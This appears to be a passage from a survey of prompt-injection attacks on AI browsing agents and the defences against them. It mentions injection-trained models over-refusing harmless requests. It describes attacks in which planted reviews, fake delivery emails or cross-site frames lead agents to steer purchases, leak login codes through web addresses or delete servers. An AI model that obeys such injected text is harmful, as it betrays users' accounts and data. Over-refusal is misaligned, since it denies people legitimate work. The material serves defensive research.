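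OpenAI shut down Atlas as a separate browser on 9 August 2026, days after Zenity's presentation, to combine it with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in one desktop app. OpenAI says the strengthened protections now cover browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. The reports of Zenity's findings don't include a retest of that app.

The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* suggests that most of the products in LayerX's test may still be vulnerable. It bases this on the companies' responses, not on new tests. Replacing a product's model can make it more resistant without a specific fix, or make it less resistant.

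### How a working attack and a low rate can both be true

In a demonstration, Zenity took over several accounts on a product whose developer had published a 1.4% success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 with the extension's improved safeguards. The two results are compatible, because a demonstration proves only that at least one attack worked on at least one version. These reports don't give the number of attempts that failed first.

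If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, a researcher who makes 50 independent attempts has about an even chance of at least one success, and one who makes 213 has a 95% chance. Someone preparing a conference talk can make that many over a few weeks, and a researcher who learns from each failure should succeed sooner. The demonstration would therefore be unsurprising even if Anthropic's figure were accurate for the version Zenity tested.

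LayerX's result is slightly more informative about how often attacks succeed, because the same idea worked on all six products. If LayerX ran the finished attack once on each product, and we treat the products as equally vulnerable, six successes out of six would imply a success rate of at least 61% at the 95% confidence level. But LayerX doesn't say how many runs it made or how many other puzzles it tried first. Even a 61% rate would be for one well-chosen attack, so it wouldn't be directly comparable to a developer's rate, which averages over many attacks, most of which fail.

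The developer's choice of scenarios matters just as much. Opus 5 without safeguards failed in only 11 of Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios, but a researcher needs only one scenario like those 11, or one the developer didn't think to include, to show a failure. A test that followed only Atlas would have missed the order that went through Rufus and counted the stopped Amazon checkout as a success for OpenAI's safeguard.

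Timing also accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic published its zero rate for Opus 5 with safeguards in July 2026, at least five months after Zenity reported its attack on the extension. The newer model may well resist that attack. Zenity's August talk doesn't show whether it does, because the attack it described dates from the previous winter.

The people who find these flaws usually gain from publishing them. Zenity (2026) announced $125 million in new funding in the week of its Black Hat talk, LayerX sells browser security, and Brave was developing a competitor to Comet. A company under criticism may dispute a finding, as Perplexity did when it called a report by the security firm SquareX "entirely false" (TechRadar, *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*). The fixes for Atlas, Comet and Cursor are good evidence that those findings were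 real. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's attempt to fix the flaw LayerX reported is some confirmation of it, but Zenity's account of its own attack remains the main evidence for the more serious takeover.

Zenity's researchers also said that Atlas had the strongest protections of the products they tested. Their judgement is useful because they had attacked all of them, and it didn't favour the argument that these products are all unsafe. But without a record of attempts, nobody can tell how much harder Atlas was to compromise than the others.

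A success rate also counts every failure equally, whether the user buys the wrong kettle or loses control of their email account. An agent that fails on one in a thousand hostile pages may be good enough for comparing kettles while signed out, but a poor choice for someone who leaves it signed in to email.

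## Can training and detectors stop injected instructions?

A developer can defend against the reviewer's line about kettle B in two ways. A detector can check the page before its text enters the agent's prompt, and a well-trained model may still ignore the line if the detector misses it. Anthropic uses both methods in Claude in Chrome.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. In their ranking, messages from the developer who builds a product on the model come first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as a browser. OpenAI has since added a rank above the developer's for its own rules.

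The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If a developer sets up a car salesman bot and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should do so because the request fits its job. Wallace and colleagues therefore needed training examples both with and without conflicting instructions.

- **Compatible instructions.** A language model wrote a compound request, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into parts. The researchers put the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top.
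- **Conflicting instructions.** The researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

For web pages, the researchers took examples of a model searching the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They trained this attacker by reinforcement learning, giving it a high score when it misled the first model so that it became more likely to repeat what worked. Some of its successful attacks were polite requests, such as asking the model to include a link to a certain website. In training, the correct answer was still the one for the search results without the inserted instructions.

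This training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63% more resistant in the main tests. It also raised resistance by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the developer's message, without any training, worked much less well. Wallace and colleagues expected even the trained model to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

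### IH-Challenge

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer training set and state the ranking as a precise rule. Start with every possible reply. Then go down the ranks, keeping only the replies that satisfy each rank's instructions, and skip any rank that would leave none. If B is the set of replies that remain and C is the set that satisfies the instructions at rank i, the rule is:

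Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set contains at least one reply; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the user asks which kettle is the better buy, and a review tells the agent to recommend kettle B. If kettle A is clearly better, an honest reply can't recommend B, so the agent ignores the review's instruction. But if the kettles are equally good, recommending B would satisfy both the user and the reviewer, so the rule, read literally, would let the reviewer break the tie. Wallace and colleagues avoided this in their training examples by treating every instruction on a web page as a conflicting one.

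Training a model to follow the ranking is harder than stating the ranking. When a model fails a difficult task, the trainer can't easily tell whether the model misjudged the ranking or couldn't do the task. If another model does the grading, the trained model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. It may also learn to refuse everything, since a refusal breaks few rules.

Guo and colleagues designed their tasks around these problems. Most tasks set a simple rule for the reply, such as never revealing a PIN or always including the word "kiwi", and a short Python program checks whether the reply follows it. In some tasks, the developer states that a password isn't confidential and the user asks for it in a way that looks forbidden, so refusing counts as a failure.

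During training, an attacking model without safety training writes the conflicting messages. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, checks whether the Python program passed the reply, and revises the message within a fixed number of tries. The model being trained then answers the final message several times and earns a reward for each reply that follows the higher-ranked rule. As that model improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

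The researchers used this method on GPT-5-Mini.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance in 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between OpenAI's rules and a developer's | 86% | 86% |
| Share of chat comparisons won against OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |

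The result on the internal prompt injection test is encouraging because the training tasks did not involve clicking, buying or sending email. That test includes attacks that try to make an agent send malicious emails, much like the resignation email that OpenAI published. The trained model also did better against messages containing a fake system message that gave the attacker authority. However, the internal test uses a fixed set of attacks, and the lower score in chat comparisons suggests that the training made the model slightly less useful.

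Attackers who could adapt still sometimes beat the trained model. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the simple text tasks and offered bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. In a separate test, the trained model stayed fixed while an automated attacker learned by reinforcement learning, and the attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

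Other researchers are extending the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks and notes that earlier published methods stop at three or four. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) runs each of two text-processing instructions as a Python program to produce a pair of answers for the model to learn from.

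All of this training relies on the software around the model to label each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more influence to anything with a privileged label. Better training could therefore make a labelling mistake like the one in CometJacking more dangerous.

### Practising on hostile pages

Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web content that contains injected instructions. Claude earns a reward when it identifies the instructions and refuses to follow them, including when they look authoritative or urgent. This may help explain why the Claude models in Leong's tests never obeyed a forged official record but often acted on a casual request from a colleague. Training on official-looking commands wouldn't necessarily teach a model to check requests that claim no authority. Anthropic's post doesn't report separate results for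 authoritative or urgent instructions, so this explanation is only a guess.

OpenAI trained an automated attacker for its Atlas browser. According to ITPro, the attacker learns from its successes and failures, and OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on the attacker's best attacks, giving priority to those that currently work. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* quotes the company as saying that the attacks can unfold over tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained an Atlas update against attacks like the resignation email.

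Such a loop focuses training on the agent's current weaknesses, but only those the automated attacker can find. Anthropic says human security researchers are consistently better than automated systems at finding creative attacks. The results for Opus 4.5 showed that a model can resist one automated attacker completely and still fail against a stronger one.

### The cost of distrusting every page

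Users often want an agent to follow a page's directions. Suppose the shopper asks the agent to return a faulty kettle, and the instructions on the shop's returns page are to enter an order number, choose a reason and print a label. An agent that ignores every instruction on a web page can't complete the return.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-ranked text, but that this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions. For browsing, they still trained the model to ignore every instruction on a page, and they listed this as something to refine. The trained model also refused or ignored more harmless requests in two tests built to look like attacks.

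IH-Challenge measures the trade-off. When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that punish needless refusals, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, losses that outweigh the gain for most users.

The returns page is legitimate because the user asked the agent to follow it, and its directions stay within that request. Developers therefore need to train the agent on pages whose directions it should follow as well as pages whose directions it should ignore.

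### How a detector works

A detector is a separate model that judges whether a page contains an injected instruction. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a detector that Perplexity released publicly.

1. Developers mark every tool that can return a stranger's text, including tools that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files.
2. When a marked tool returns something, the software passes the raw content to the detector. It removes any summary that an AI wrote, because an attacker could have influenced the summary.
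3. The software splits long pages into chunks and checks them in parallel. One suspicious chunk is enough to flag the whole page.
4. The agent's model plans its next step while the detector works, which hides most of the delay.
5. If the detector raises an alarm, the software replaces the page with a notice explaining what happened.

Without the notice, the agent might assume the page had failed to load and try again. The notice leaves out the attacker's text so the agent can't fall for it while explaining the danger to the user. Anthropic's detectors also look for manipulated images and deceptive buttons or pop-ups, and Claude behaves differently when a detector raises an alarm.

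In a test on 3,680 pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the injected pages, and 97.8% of the pages it flagged were injected. The researchers aimed to flag 1% of clean pages by mistake, but their published scores imply about 1.7%. They note that a system that handled alarms more efficiently could accept a false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% and catch many more attacks. BrowseSafe took under a second per page, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds and refused to judge hundreds of the pages.

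The detector did worse on unfamiliar attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured this by training versions of it without certain examples and then testing them on those examples. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1.

| Left out of training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.905 |
| The websites in the test | 0.935 |
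| The types of attack in the test | 0.863 |
| The positions on the page in the test | 0.788 |

More than 20 detectors found instructions in hidden parts of a page more easily than instructions blended into visible text, so an instruction in a well-written review would be among the harder ones to detect. Their average accuracy was 84.9% on blunt commands and 74.6% on commands disguised as ordinary site text, where guessing would score 50%.

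### Pages that differ only in the injection

A detector can score well in a test without learning to recognise injections. If the hostile pages come mostly from forums and the clean ones from news sites, it may learn to recognise forums instead. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether the injection is present. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection came from a live website that a working browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the injection's exact wording and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

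They provided every page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot, and checked that the injection was still present in each. The collection covers dozens of languages. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because an English injection was placed on a page in another language.

Chen and colleagues trained two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard on these pairs, one for text and one for screenshots. For comparison, they had general models classify the same pages. Of those models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score in every text form. The catch rates below are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm figures.

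| Form of the page | BrowseSafe-Guard: injected pages caught | BrowseSafe-Guard: clean pages flagged | GPT-6 Astra: injected pages caught | GPT-6 Astra: clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98% | 1.4% | 97% | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.4% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% | 96% | 13.8% |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% | Not tested | Not tested |

GPT-6 Astra caught nearly every attack but flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of clean pages but missed more attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did best on HTML, perhaps because converting a page to another text form removes clues in the markup. A developer can raise its threshold for flagging a page so that it flags only about 1% of clean pages in any text form. It then catches 97% of injected HTML pages, but only about 84% of injected pages in the other two forms.

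These catch rates may be higher than detectors would achieve on the web as a whole. The researchers found the injections with an existing detector and a list of suspicious phrases, then kept only those that several leading models agreed on, so the collection excludes any attack that all of these missed. About 96% of the injections are explicit commands, and BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on other injections from the same collection.

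A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues also gave 15 models ordinary tasks on the injected pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. The two tests were separate, so a model may not have detected the instruction while working on the task. The researchers also counted partial compliance, such as adopting a format the attacker wanted, as following an injection. Even so, the finding is a good reason to run a detector as a separate step.

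### Why most alarms would be false

In the BrowseSafe test, 97.8% of alarms were correct, but about half of the test pages contained an attack. Nearly all pages on the real web are clean, so even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms.

Suppose one page in 10,000 carries an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injected pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If agents read a million pages, the results are:

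| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected pages | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean pages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. Khodayari and colleagues found about one injected page in 124,000 in their crawl, and at that rate fewer than 0.1% of alarms would be correct. If one page in 10,000 is injected, the detector could flag only about one clean page in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct.

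Chen and colleagues' data collection gives a rough real-world example of how often a detector's alarms are correct. They started with about 603,000 pages that a detector had flagged and about 550,000 that matched suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash vote on each page, and only 58,036 pages (5.3%) got enough votes to count as injected. Even if the detector had flagged all of those pages, at most about 11% of its alarms would have been correct.

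A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. In the million-page example, the chance that a page contains an injection is one in 10,000 before the check and about one in 198,000 if the detector passes it. Deciding what to do with flagged pages is harder. If an agent reads 50 clean pages for a task and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Blocking every flagged page would frustrate the user and could make the task impossible.

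A second check would help. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model. If another detector with the same error rates checked all 10,094 flagged pages, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 attacks and 100 clean pages would remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms would be correct. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because both detectors may well flag the same harmless pages.

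### Is detecting an attack like detecting a lie?

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that systems that screen incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks. It compared the task to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context". Its example was the office email claiming that the reader's assistant had full authorisation. The email's text can't show whether that claim is true, because that depends on the employer's arrangements.

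The argument is convincing for a review that falsely claims the maker has recalled kettle A. The review contains no command, and a true recall notice could use the same words. A detector may also not see the user's request. In the classification tests by Chen and colleagues, the detectors received the page but not the user's task, so they couldn't tell whether an instruction on the page was related to that task.

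But a detector can sometimes flag an attack without checking whether its statements are true. The office email told the reader what an "assistant tool" was allowed to do, and colleagues rarely write to each other that way. Hidden text and commands addressed to AI readers are also suspicious. Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are explicit commands, so OpenAI's comparison fits the most sophisticated attacks better than typical ones.

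Even an imperfect detector can make attacks take more effort. In general, defences that stop recorded attacks have done much worse against attackers who can revise their attacks. Chen and colleagues tested how much a detector helps against such attackers by using BrowseSafe-Guard to screen pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The attacker began with a recorded injection and had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, with detailed feedback after each failure.

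| Measure | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Tasks where an attack succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Tasks where an attack succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts, counting each failed search as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Legitimate tasks completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

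The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but a persistent attacker usually got past it. It also kept the agent from completing some legitimate tasks. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a check on the trained model's replies. The check slowed an attacker that learned from its failures, but the attacker's success rate still rose.

The deterrent effect of an extra seven attempts depends on where the attacker can make them. Anyone can download the original BrowseSafe and practise against it in private, where automated attempts take little effort. If a company keeps its detector secret, attackers have to experiment on the live product, where each failure gives the company a chance to notice them.

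Of the 862 attacks that succeeded against the protected agent, 848 used pages that the detector had allowed. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task. Other attackers wanted the agent to change something, for example by sending a message, and 194 of those attacks succeeded. In 182 of them, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

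## Can the system limit what a deceived agent does?

Detectors miss some attacks and trained models obey some of them, so a developer has to expect that an agent will sometimes be deceived. The software around the model can still limit the damage. OpenAI recommended this approach in March 2026, using a method from older security engineering called source-sink analysis. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a product review or an email. A sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a developer who can't keep hostile text out of the prompt can still restrict the sinks.

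### From an email to a leak

Suppose the shopper has bought a kettle and asks the agent to find the delivery email and open the tracking page. An attacker has sent a fake delivery email that tells AI assistants to add the newest login code in the mailbox to the end of the tracking page's web address. If nothing stops it, the attack takes five steps.

1. The email's text enters the model's prompt. This is the source.
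2. The model accepts the instruction as part of the task.
3. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a login code.
4. The model writes an address on the attacker's site, with the code at the end.
5. The browser requests that address, and the code appears in the attacker's server log. This is the sink, and in terms of Trail of Bits' trust zones, data has left the chat context for an outside server.

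| Defence | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1 | Withholds the email if it recognises the injected instruction |
| Training | 2 | Makes the model less likely to accept the instruction |
| Plan fixed in advance (CaMeL) | 3 | Leaves the agent with no step for finding login codes |
| Separate critic (Chrome) | 3 or 5 | Can reject the mailbox search or the visit to the attacker's site |
| Limits on sites (Chrome) | 5 | Keep the agent off sites unrelated to the task |
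| Address check (Safe Url) | 5 | Stops the agent from silently opening an address that isn't already public |
| Confirmation prompt | 5 | Lets the user refuse |

Detectors and training fail if the attack looks innocent to a model that has read it. The other defences can work even when the email has fooled the main model.

### Checking the address

A web address can carry data as well as a destination, so the leak in this example doesn't require the agent to submit a form or send a message. It can also happen in the background, when an agent loads an image or previews a link. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence that the company calls Safe Url.

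Safe Url compares the exact address an agent wants to open with an index of public addresses, which a crawler builds without access to any user's conversations or accounts. An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent can open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so an address that starts on a trusted site can end on an attacker's. A strict list would also produce many false alarms.

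In the delivery example, the address with the login code wouldn't match. But the genuine tracking address might not match either, because it probably contains the shopper's parcel number. The check could therefore interrupt the task even when there is no attack.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the original flaw in 2023, points out that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice of public pages. Visiting one of *n* equally likely pages conveys log₂ *n* bits, or about five bits for 36 pages. Stealing an email this way would be slow, but stealing a short code is more practical. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem, and the researcher still considers the check a significant improvement.

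Safe Url guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak data through the address itself. It doesn't guarantee that a page is truthful and, as described, wouldn't stop an agent from typing a login code into a form on a well-known page.

### Chrome's critic and site limits

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google protects the Gemini agent in its browser. The main model reads pages and plans actions, and Parker accepts that this makes it inherently vulnerable to injections. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. If the critic vetoes an action, the main model has to revise its plan and can return control to the user after repeated failures.

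The critic should flag an attempt to get a login code when the agent's task is to find a parcel. It would be less likely to catch the effect of the planted kettle review. If the user asked for the better kettle, "add kettle B to the basket" fits the goal just as well as "add kettle A to the basket". The critic can't detect that the review influenced the choice, because the isolation that protects it also prevents it from reading the reviews.

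Chrome's design also limits which sites the agent can use for each task. The agent may read one set of sites, and may click and type only on a smaller set of them. A gating function, which doesn't read untrusted pages either, decides whether a new site is relevant. A fixed check, much like Safe Url, allows an address written by the model only if it is known and public. However, the first version tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, so it didn't yet limit reading separately.

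Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, payment or message, which suggests that this protection depends partly on a model recognising when a pause is needed.

Parker gives no attack success rates. In Zenity's later demonstrations, planted history entries led Gemini in Chrome to delete live servers, so these layers have not stopped every attack, though the reports don't show which layers were active at the time.

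### Planning before reading

Chrome's critic checks actions proposed by a model that may have been deceived. CaMeL, a research design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired the critic, has a model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains CaMeL's main parts.

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the emails or pages.
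2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an email or page, a quarantined model reads the text and returns a value, such as a link. It can't change the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and uses those labels to decide whether an action may go ahead.

For the delivery task, the program might find the shop's latest email, extract the tracking link and open it. The fake email could supply a bad link, but it couldn't add a search for login codes. A rule could also use the labels to stop the agent from opening a link from an unknown sender. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that allows or forbids email altogether. If the sandbox allows email, a deceived agent can still send private data in a plausible message.

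Frontier models complete far fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and tests it on OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. At best, the planned version completed about 57 tasks for every 100 that an ordinary agent completed with a frontier model. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the plan gave them a structure they couldn't produce themselves.

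The plans have to cover every situation the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL plans in AgentDojo, where agents use clearly defined tools. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run in a given run of the plan.

An attacker can exploit those branches. Suppose the plan is to buy kettle A, or kettle B if the maker has recalled A. A reviewer who invents a recall can get the agent to buy B without giving an order or adding a step. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their version, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it while following its standard routine for closing such notices. They had left out CaMeL's data rules because the same click might open a tab or confirm a payment, so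 it has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested branch steering on 101 tasks. The attack succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one whose only defence was planning in advance. No attack succeeded against an agent protected by COBRA, the defence the paper proposes. Before the agent reads anything, COBRA sets limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and which values it may send. COBRA enforces these limits on the network requests that clicks produce, so it doesn't have to interpret the clicks.

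COBRA reportedly kept 97% of the performance on harmless tasks of an agent that already planned in advance, so the figure doesn't show how much performance is lost compared with an ordinary agent. The same researchers wrote the defence and the benchmark, and their attacker couldn't adapt to the agent's particular plan. COBRA's strictest limits need an approved description of a site's operations. Without one, it restricts only which sites the agent contacts, so it wouldn't stop the agent from switching between the two kettles, which are on the same site.

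### Why an agent undoes the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy doesn't restrict an agent, because the browser treats the agent's actions as the user's own. The policy stops a script in one origin from reading another origin's data, even if one page embeds the other in a frame. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port number, so `https://shop.example` and `http://shop.example` are different origins.

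In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They asked each agent about pages that contained frames from other sites. Four of the seven read the frames.

| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Reads hidden password characters |
|---|---|---|---|
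| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The danger comes from combining the first two abilities. Suppose an advertisement on the shop's account page contains an instruction to summarise the whole page and type the summary into the advertisement's form. A deceived agent could enter account details that the advertisement's own scripts couldn't read. Security between the two sites then depends entirely on how well the agent resists injections.

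Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full theft only on Atlas. Gemini, Claude and Comet met the conditions for it but refused a simple instruction on the page. According to the researchers, OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack. That objection is relevant to how easy the attack is, but a better injection could still exploit the agent's access across sites.

The restricted browsers were safer largely because they could do less. According to the University of Washington, the least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, also had the most limited capabilities. (Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research.) Chrome's limits on sites are meant to avoid this trade-off, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider it unclear how Chrome judges relevance and how well that judgement resists hostile input.

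### A rule that follows the data

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) is a separate study from the Washington paper, despite the similar title. It cites the Washington paper as earlier work that identified the problem but did not measure how often it occurs or propose a way to enforce the policy.

In the main test, an agent handled private data on one site and then visited a second site containing an injection. In the published results for Atlas with GPT-5.5, the agent copied the targeted data to the second site in 99 of 150 runs. It did so in 29 of 30 runs on forms that the attacker controlled completely and 12 of 30 on GitHub pages. Another test had no attacker. The user asked an open-source browser, BrowserOS, to summarise a page and type the summary into a box on it. The page contained a frame from another site, and private data from the frame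 ended up in the box every time.

The proposed defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. If the agent combines or summarises data, the result keeps the labels of all its sources. When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard interrupts if any of the text's labels differ from the page's origin, and the user can approve or deny the action. The agent can therefore type a shop's price into that shop's own form without a warning, but typing it into an email triggers one.

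SOPGuard reduced violations in BrowserOS to zero in the main tests. It increased running time by 2% to 6%, with no statistically detectable drop in completed tasks. On hostile pages from the same benchmark, the BrowseSafe detector missed 41% to 64% of injections, so tracking data was far more reliable here than trying to recognise attacks.

The finding of zero violations doesn't show how often real users would approve a theft, because an approved transfer doesn't count as a violation. The agent's own model also identifies which earlier data went into a new sentence, and an attacker could try to manipulate that judgment. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks and found only a slight increase in violations, but they expect that stronger attacks may be possible.

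The rule also checks only text that the agent types into a page, so it doesn't catch harmful clicks. It can't distinguish a kettle review from the shop's checkout, or a search term that the page repeats from the shop's own words, because they all have the same origin.

### When the instruction seems to come from the user

These defences mostly depend on the assumption that the software can correctly identify what the user asked for. In the CometJacking attack, the browser's agent received text from a link as if it were the user's own prompt. Nobody seems to have tested all the defences against this kind of attack, but their designs suggest how each would perform.

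| Defence | Instruction in page content | Link text submitted as the user's prompt | False claim that the user has consented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Url | Stops silent leaks through unfamiliar addresses | Still works | Still works |
| Chrome's critic | Can veto actions that don't fit the user's goal | Fails, because the attacker sets the goal | Should work, because the critic doesn't read the page |
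| Chrome's site limits | Exclude unrelated sites | Weak, because the attacker can make a site seem relevant | Should work |
| CaMeL | Prevents new steps | Fails, because the planner writes the attacker's plan | Prevents new steps, but the claim might steer a branch |
| SOPGuard | Flags data moving between sites | Still works | Still works |
| Confirmation prompt | Works if the user notices | Works if the user notices | Works if the user notices |

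CaMeL and the critic protect strongly against strangers' text on a page, but they depend on the original request being trustworthy. COBRA has the same weakness because it derives its limits from that request. Safe Url and SOPGuard hold up better because they check where data is going, regardless of who gave the instruction. However, ChatGPT appears to treat any address in the user's message as safe, according to Embrace The Red. If so, an attacker who wrote the message could send the agent to a chosen page for further instructions, although an address written in advance couldn't contain secrets the attacker didn't yet know.

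In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues recommend addressing this route as Jordà does, by checking where a prompt came from. They forged user prompts in nine agentic browsers and extensions, assuming that a web page had already compromised part of the browser.

A false claim of consent is easier to handle. If a review says the user has already approved a purchase, the software can ignore the claim and ask the user. COBRA also asks for missing security-critical details while writing the plan, before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote.

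### Harm within the permitted task

None of these defences would reliably stop the original kettle attack. The user asks which kettle is better, and the agent has to read reviews to answer. CaMeL's planner can set those steps in advance, but the quarantined model still reads the reviews and returns "kettle B". That answer involves no unfamiliar address, unrelated site or forbidden step, and no private data moves. If the user asked the agent to buy a kettle, adding kettle B to the basket would appear to the critic to match the request.

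The same problem arises when the agent writes a biased summary instead of making a purchase. Suppose a planted review leads the agent to leave out every complaint about B. The summary goes only to the user, its intended reader. The harm comes when the user acts on it, and by then the software has no agent action to block.

False information can also affect an agent after it leaves a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents combined facts from pages the user had visited earlier. They warn that, even without an injected instruction, a fake bank's phone number could enter an agent's memory and reappear when the user later asks for the real bank's number.

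A developer can reduce this kind of harm by having the agent show which reviews support its recommendation or compare sources that the reviewer doesn't control. These measures improve the agent's judgement but can't guarantee a good choice, whereas blocking an address guarantees that the browser sends nothing to it.

### What a confirmation prompt can do

Most of these designs send doubtful cases to the user, which works only if the user reads the prompt and can judge it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research on older security warnings, which found that people don't reliably notice or act on them and that frequent permission requests lead to less secure behaviour. OpenAI makes a similar point about Safe Url, which is one reason it wanted few false alarms.

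If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request a year is hostile, the user would approve about 7,300 harmless requests for every one that deserves refusal. A user who has learned to click "Approve" without reading provides little protection against the hostile request.

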